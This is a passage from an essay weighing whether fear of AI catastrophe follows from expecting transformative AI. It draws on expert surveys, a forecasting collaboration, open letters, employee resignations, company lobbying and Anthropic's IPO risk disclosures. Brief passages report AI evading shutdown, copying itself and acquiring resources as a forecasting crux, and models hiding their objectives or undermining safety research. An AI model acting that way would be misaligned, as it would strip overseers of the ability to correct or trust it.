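However, the comparison includes very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people if all 111 had answered. Every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. If one of them had answered 2 instead of 4, the group's average would have dropped by 0.29. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

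Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who wanted AGI sooner were also more likely to think the risks were overstated. So although the group that thought AGI most achievable worried most about it, the people keenest on it worried least, which is surprising if enthusiasm produces the warnings.

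This doesn't show that enthusiasm makes people complacent. Their view of the danger may have come first, since someone who has concluded that AI is easy to control has less reason to delay it. But if enthusiasm for AGI usually led to alarm, as some critics suggest, we would expect enthusiasts to worry more than others.

Many respondents also took the risks seriously without expecting AGI soon. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both.

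Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gain resources. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23. Worry could also lead people to read about the danger. Field gave each participant one of four short readings at random, and their opinions barely changed. A brief excerpt is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would worry if they were better informed.

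### What thousands of researchers said in 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their results from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They defined *high-level machine intelligence* as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be possible by 2047.

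Participants were then asked to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

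Multiplying the first two figures shows that about a third of all the researchers expected AI to turn out well and still saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Of all participants, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so more than half of the researchers who were worried by this standard in 2023 were hopeful overall, as Amodei is.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, wrote that high hopes and dire concerns "are usually found together". That slightly overstates the result, since only 48% of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 79% of everyone else did, so optimism went with less worry, though many optimists were still worried.

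These answers are about how good or bad AI will be, not how soon it will arrive. Grace and her colleagues had asked similar groups of researchers about both in 2016 and 2022, so we can compare how the two sets of answers changed over time.

| Year of survey | Date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share who wanted society to give safety research more priority |
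|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date hardly changed, but support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the expected date became 13 years earlier, yet support for safety research rose by only two more points, and the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If earlier dates were the main cause of concern, the larger increase in support should have come in 2023.

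There is a reason not to make too much of this. The question told participants to assume that the machines would exist, so their answers measure only the conditional risk. Someone who kept that risk at 5% but expected the machines 13 years sooner would face more danger in the next few decades. Still, early arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which should have raised the conditional risk, and the researchers as a group didn't seem to draw that conclusion. (The participants were also different people each year, though Grace and colleagues found that adding researchers from more conferences made little difference.)

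A comparison of regions fits better with the view that people who expect more from AI worry more about it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than other researchers did, and their median estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment were higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The two groups probably differ in many other ways, so the earlier expected dates may not be the cause of the higher risk estimates.

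Critics have questioned the survey's extinction figures, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried people may have been more willing to do so. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. The best evidence against this bias is that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

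If people who have barely thought about the question give the same 5% median as people who have thought about it a lot, that figure may reflect a habit of using small round numbers for unlikely events more than any reasoning about AI. People's answers would then be only loosely connected to when they expect transformative AI.

The forecast dates are unreliable too. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every *task*, and others when they could do every *occupation*. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, cites this gap as a sign that wording strongly affects the answers. It also reports that experts in 2025 disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of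 the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at about 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

Most of the researchers' concern had little to do with superhuman machines. When asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 73% for rulers using AI to control their people, and 71% for worsening inequality. People can worry about all three even if they think AI will never outdo humans at everything.

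AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Expected dates had evidently moved closer again, but the word "unsafe" leaves open whether estimates of the danger also rose.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample is small and the interviewers chose whom to approach, but concern seems to have been more widespread than the expectation of explosive growth.

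### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI because they haven't heard each other's reasons. It brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were worried about AI, all of them specialists whom staff at Open Philanthropy or other effective altruists had recommended. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

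The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions don't account for all of this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

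The institute then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. For example, someone might put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If the event would lower her estimate to 6.2% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, whether it happens is a crux for her. Her current estimate is the average of those two, weighted by their chances. A crux brings opponents together if they expect its answer to move their estimates closer to each other.

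One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. Yet the sceptics thought a catastrophe was less than a hundredth as likely as the worried group did.

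The groups did disagree about when AI would displace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. These answers are also expectations about AI, but they concern its power as well as its ability. Someone who thinks people will keep control of very capable machines for four centuries has already largely decided how dangerous those machines are. If we count that belief as part of "expecting transformative AI", expectation explains much of the gap, partly because it then includes some of what it was supposed to explain.

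The two groups' other main disagreements were about whether AI would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that humans' arrival on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

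The two sides were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing in the next thousand years. Some sceptics also objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This sceptic was concerned, in the sense of judging that a risk justifies action now. A large gap in P(doom) can therefore exaggerate the gap in concern.

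Open Philanthropy paid for the project and helped choose the participants on one side, and the institute selected people because they disagreed strongly. The results therefore can't show how expecting more from AI relates to worrying about it in a typical group of experts. They are better evidence about why informed opponents continue to disagree.

### When the generalists raised their expectations

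Superforecasters used to expect less from AI than specialists did. In a 2022 tournament whose results Grace and colleagues quote, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. The two groups still differed about the pace of progress in 2025. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts put the chance at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

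That difference in expectations has since nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave a 35% chance, and superforecasters 31.5%, to an impact of level 9 or above, which is roughly what "transformative AI" means.

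The panel's definition of AGI required the AI to be on sale, outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

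The institute asked the same people the question about impact twice, nine months apart, so we can see how individuals changed their minds. On Silver's scale, superforecasters' estimates rose by an average of 0.39 and experts' by 0.20.

Despite their higher expectations, 69.8% of the superforecasters in the same survey predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The 2023 survey showed that a person can predict a positive effect and still fear a catastrophe, and the institute's summary gives no new estimates of extinction risk. But the two groups judge AI's effects differently even though they have nearly identical expectations about its power and timing.

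The safety leaders surveyed that February expected AGI 17 years earlier than the panel's experts. Part of the difference comes from the definitions of AGI, though it's hard to say which was stricter, because the safety leaders' definition included manual jobs. Several of the leaders said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

### What the two camps disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and used several language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks into premises and conclusions. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for points where they were incompatible. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after all the other disagreements between the two arguments were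 resolved.

Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements include a forecast (whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and a question of cause and effect (whether a world with many well-behaved AIs could recover if one of them failed badly).

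Disagreements about how soon or how powerful AI will be count as forecasts in this scheme, so they account for at most about a quarter of the root disagreements. The real share is probably lower, because forecasts also include predictions about safety, such as LeCun's that everyone will have an AI assistant to protect them from manipulation. When guests argued about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements. Expectations seem to matter more to fears of unemployment than to fears of extinction.

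These percentages count points of disagreement without weighing their importance, and one forecast might matter more to a speaker than five causal claims. Fridman's guests, who are famous and talkative, may also be unrepresentative. Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. Their overall result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration, although the two studies used very different methods.

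If disagreements about causes matter most, an argument about how AI could go wrong should be able to raise people's concern without any news of technical progress. A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 was a small test of this. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why superhuman AI could kill everyone, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing AI largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers.

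The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Nothing about AI had changed in that hour, but Kestin and Soares did not ask about timelines, so the talk may have changed the audience's timelines too. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for one answer may feel some pressure to give it. The effect on newcomers is believable, but it is better evidence of how opinions form than of whether the new ones are right.

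### Why the public can expect less and worry more

The American public expects less from AI than experts do and worries about it more. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Among the experts, 56% predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 51% of the public said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

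Pew's figures are dated, but the Forecasting Research Institute survey still found a gap between the public and experts in spring 2026. In that survey, 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect on the country, a much smaller share than among experts or superforecasters. The public's average rating on Silver's scale was 7.25, compared with about 8 for the other two groups. Its median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour programming tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts. The difference between Pew's 17% and this survey's 42% is too large to attribute to a change in opinion without checking who answered and what choices they had, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than either percentage.

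The public was wary of AI even when it expected more from it than experts did, so we can't conclude that low expectations cause its worry. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans surveyed in 2018 gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, much sooner than experts expected. At the time, 34% thought it would be harmful and 26% thought it would be beneficial. The public has since come to expect less than experts do, but it has stayed wary.

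Part of the explanation is that "more concerned than excited" measures concern relative to excitement. A programmer might expect AI to cure cancer, raise her salary and put some translators out of work, while a translator expects only to lose his job. He expects far less from AI than she does but has much more reason to dislike it. Pew found that 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while only 24% of the public thought so and 43% expected it to harm them.

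Many of the public's worries also don't depend on transformative AI. In the 2026 survey, 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 68.4% of the experts. But only 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 72.7% of the experts.

Concern also depends on trust, since a person who doubts that companies or the government will handle AI responsibly can worry about even modest systems. In Pew's survey, more than half of both the public and the experts feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The experts were far more hopeful than the public about the technology but about as likely to want stronger rules.

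Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can easily agree with that statement without having any view about how likely extinction is or when powerful AI will arrive.

### How much of concern expectation explains

Fear of losing control to superhuman AI depends on expecting such AI, as Clark argued. The groups that worry most about it, such as the people at the February summit, also tend to expect it soonest. This is partly because of who chooses to work on AI safety and partly because of the time limits in survey questions. If a survey asks for the risk of catastrophe before 2100, someone who expects AGI in 2090 is estimating the risk over only ten years, while someone who expects it in 2033 is estimating it over 67.

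Among people who already expect powerful AI, timelines explain much less. The 6% from the February survey is probably too low, because unreliable answers make any correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the dates × reliability of the risk estimates)

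A reliability of 1 would mean that people's answers contained no noise. Changing the wording of a question can move the dates people give considerably, so both reliabilities might be as low as 0.5. If they are, the corrected correlation is −0.5. Even with this generous correction, timelines account for only 25% of the variation in estimates of risk. The summit drew a narrow range of people, which may hide a stronger connection in the wider population. But the 2023 collaboration included confirmed sceptics, and its two sides were almost equally confident that very capable AI would arrive.

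Beliefs about control seem to matter more. In Field's survey, respondents who thought they could always turn AI off were also more likely to call the risks overstated. The root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy were about control, as were most of the differences that remained after eight weeks of argument in 2023. The arrival date of transformative AI may hardly matter for worries about false information, surveillance or lonely people with artificial friends.

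People also take their views from one another. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk by 2030. The institute thought this was mostly because people would assume their peers had learned something new. Relying on peers in this way could also lead a group to share both its timelines and its fears without one belief having caused the other.

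A better test would ask the same people over several years when they expect transformative AI and, separately, how likely they think a catastrophe is if it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already follows people this way, and recorded a rise in their expectations between 2025 and 2026. If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe once transformative AI arrives also rose, that would be the best evidence yet that expecting more from AI makes people worry more about it.

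## Who gives the warnings, what it costs them, and what AI companies do

People give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers are anonymous. We learn more when people sign a public letter, resign or lobby for a law, because others can see who did it and what they stood to lose. We can also use these actions to test the predictions of the commercial explanations.

### Why people signed the pause letter

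On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known open letter on the subject. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute lists 31,810 signatures but does not break them down by employer. A higher figure, more than 50,000, was circulating within two months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

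Critics accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). The charge is most plausible against Elon Musk, who had registered his AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. He could have used a six-month pause to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, had invested in Anthropic, which was also behind OpenAI at the time.

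Musk's motives are weak evidence of why others signed the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They mainly contacted the first hundred with public email addresses and others at MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory had not read all of it.

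The respondents signed to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. They worried about false information, unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few also feared extinction, including the programmer James Koppel, who said that even a 1% chance of it would be enough reason not to build such systems. Every respondent was also excited about some part of AI, and Struckman and Kupiec call most of them "technologists and enthusiasts first".

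The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. But these signatories weren't mostly believers in an approaching apocalypse, and most had no obvious way to profit from a pause, which counts against two popular accounts of the letter.

### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. It said, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed. Altman had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) pointed out that the new statement avoided this problem by not mentioning a pause.

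The published list has about 690 names. Roughly 143 of them, or one in five, belonged to employees of companies that build AI: 85 at Google and Google DeepMind, 29 at OpenAI, 15 at Anthropic and 14 elsewhere. The rest included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and hundreds of professors. Most signatories had no AI product to sell, although a few of the professors also had posts at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and others may have had grants or shares that don't appear on the list.

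Signing this statement didn't always mean expecting a catastrophe. Vardi signed it, although he had told Struckman and Kupiec that he wasn't saying whether doomsday was coming. Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known optimists about AI, signed it too.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's research institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone in a bar shouting to be held back from a fight, but thought most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said many people in the field had been expressing such fears only in private.

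Meredith Whittaker made a more specific criticism, that some of the signatories had the power to pause AI development themselves. That was true of the three chief executives, but each could say that pausing alone would only put the other two ahead. Their later responses to proposals that everyone pause together are therefore a better test.

### What happens when a statement makes a demand

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and its website later listed 134,015 signatures.

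Very few of the signatories worked for leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, although its newsletter had mentioned researchers from Meta. The only chief executive it found was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai. These 16 people were about one in 4,000 of the early signatories.

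The two shares aren't comparable, because anyone could sign in 2025, while the 2023 list consisted of experts and public figures. The absolute numbers are more informative. About 143 company employees signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of their employers, and 16 signed the 2025 one, which called for a ban that would have stopped their employers' most ambitious work. Critics can reasonably say that the executives' concern ended once it required a sacrifice. But someone can fear superintelligence and still think a ban is unenforceable or badly designed.

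A third approach attracted far more company staff. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

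| Company | Signatories on the first evening | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These figures come from the researcher Andrew Trask, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. More than nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign in the first days, which suggests that the company's public image overstates how many of its staff will campaign. (Some may not have heard about the statement in time.)

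The companies would give up nothing by making the statement unless the government acted, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage. But a worried person in a race would also ask for such a slowdown. Anthropic's own commitments have moved in the same direction. In 2023 it promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise, arguing that stopping while rivals continued would not make the world safer.

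### People who risked money to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 is the hardest to explain by self-interest. OpenAI was asking people who left to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, or about 85% of his family's wealth. Journalists revealed the terms the following month, OpenAI withdrew the threat, and he kept the shares.

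That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers to the board and to regulators. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. At least five of the seven who gave their names had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, as had their chief executives. Employees could evidently warn about AI in general without the risk they faced in warning about their employer.

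Leaving an AI company can also pay well. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left that month and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months. Neither man had to give up a lucrative career, though this doesn't show that the warnings were insincere.

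People who resign also don't always warn about the same thing. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. Departing researchers had previously aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Someone suspicious of Anthropic could say it gained from that criticism as the supposedly safer alternative, but this is harder to say of criticism from Coxon, who accused both companies and called on other employees to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

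People with no AI product to sell can still have a financial interest in warning about AI. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, and Kokotajlo now runs a research organisation that depends on donations. Both organisations would struggle to raise money if donors stopped worrying about AI. But Bengio could almost certainly have earned far more by joining an AI company, and Kokotajlo by staying at one, so money is probably not their main motive.

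### Companies that warn and companies that don't

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely made the best-known reply to the claim that the technology industry invented the idea that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that if such warnings helped big technology companies, we would expect their leaders to give them. He looked at the world's ten most valuable companies, nine of which were in technology, and found that Musk was the only current leader among them who had said plainly that AI might end humanity.

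The others mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the way AI works to a microwave oven. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

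Zuckerberg's meeting is good evidence that at least one large company thought the warnings would be bad for business. The rest of Lovely's argument counts against the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole is behind the warnings, but not against the narrower claim that AI companies in need of outside investors are. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI out of their profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade outsiders to give them billions. If danger attracts investors, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to talk about it, and they do.

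There are exceptions. Google's profits fund Hassabis's work, yet he signed the extinction statement. The French company Mistral needed outside money just as OpenAI did, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed such fears. A simpler explanation, that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were founded by people who were already worried, fits these cases better.

The division between companies has also weakened. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed the extinction statement. Three years later, Meta's chief scientist and about 60 of its other employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". In that time the models had become much more capable, while Meta's business hadn't changed in a way that would make warnings profitable.

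### OpenAI's change of tone

OpenAI is the best example for the other side. Altman wrote about extinction in 2015, before he had a company to promote, but the mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit then became one of OpenAI's main attractions for researchers. It began as a non-profit and hired people whom richer companies were trying to keep. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value. His reasons included the freedom to publish, so fear of AI was only part of the appeal.

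As OpenAI grew, Altman talked less about extinction. In a 2024 essay on the future of AI, the only specific downside he mentioned was disruption to jobs. In 2023 he had proposed licences for the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told American senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after Sutskever and Leike left. A cynic would say that warning about AI had brought in talent and goodwill, and that OpenAI no longer needed the warnings once it had customers.

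Lovely thinks that OpenAI has gained more than any other company from talk of AI's danger, but guesses that Altman believed in the danger in 2015. He blames Altman's later change of tone on pressure from investors and regulators, but allows that Altman may have changed his mind as the technology developed. We can't tell from Altman's public statements which explanation is right, since each would lead to the same change of tone.

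The change still counts against the claim that warnings attract investment. OpenAI was raising record sums in 2025, when Altman was downplaying the danger. If warnings helped him raise money, he stopped giving them when they would have been most valuable. They may have been more useful earlier, when OpenAI had no product and needed idealistic researchers more than customers.

### What the companies lobbied for

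SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first serious test of whether the companies wanted binding rules. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and they could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it that September.

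| Company | Leaders had warned of extinction by 2024? | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Supported |
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | Did not support |
| Google | Yes, at Google DeepMind | Opposed | Did not support |
| Meta | No | Opposed | Did not support |
| xAI | Yes | Musk supported | Did not support |

OpenAI's opposition to California's AI safety bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that it gave warnings in order to get regulation. It argued that safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, complained that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill,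 including some whose employers opposed it.

Defenders of the regulatory capture theory can answer that SB 1047 exempted small developers, so it offered large companies little protection from new competitors, and that those companies might still have wanted a federal licensing system they could help design. But Altman's licensing proposal also covered only the most powerful models, so there is no clear case of OpenAI lobbying for the kind of rule the theory predicts.

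Anthropic's record is mixed. It wanted SB 1047 to let California sue after a disaster, or when one was imminent, but not merely because a company had taken poor precautions. Legislators largely agreed, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported SB 53 more firmly a year later. That law sets disclosure rules, makes companies report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't let the state block a model.

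The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Most of the industry's campaign money therefore went toward opposing the kind of rules that warnings supposedly help bring about.

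Anthropic asked for weaker rules in private than in public. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

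Earlier that year, Amodei had publicly proposed giving the government the power to block any model that failed a test. Perhaps Anthropic thought Congress would pass only a weaker version. It may also have wanted credit for proposing strict rules without having to follow them. Either way, the draft looks like ordinary corporate lobbying for lighter rules, and a company trying to shut out small competitors would have had little reason to write it.

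### What Anthropic told its investors

In September 2026, *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) asked how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation in a share offering. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

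The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It filled 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary problems, such as losing important staff or paying for computers it turns out not to need.

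Some warnings are unusually specific. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. The company told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

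American law gives every company a reason to list too many risks in its prospectus. Shareholders can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, but they rarely have grounds to sue because it contains too many warnings. After Amodei and Hubinger had spoken publicly about extinction, leaving out that risk would have been reckless. So although the company got as much publicity as it could have wanted if it were using danger to impress investors, the prospectus is equally weak evidence of a sales campaign and of its leaders' sincerity.

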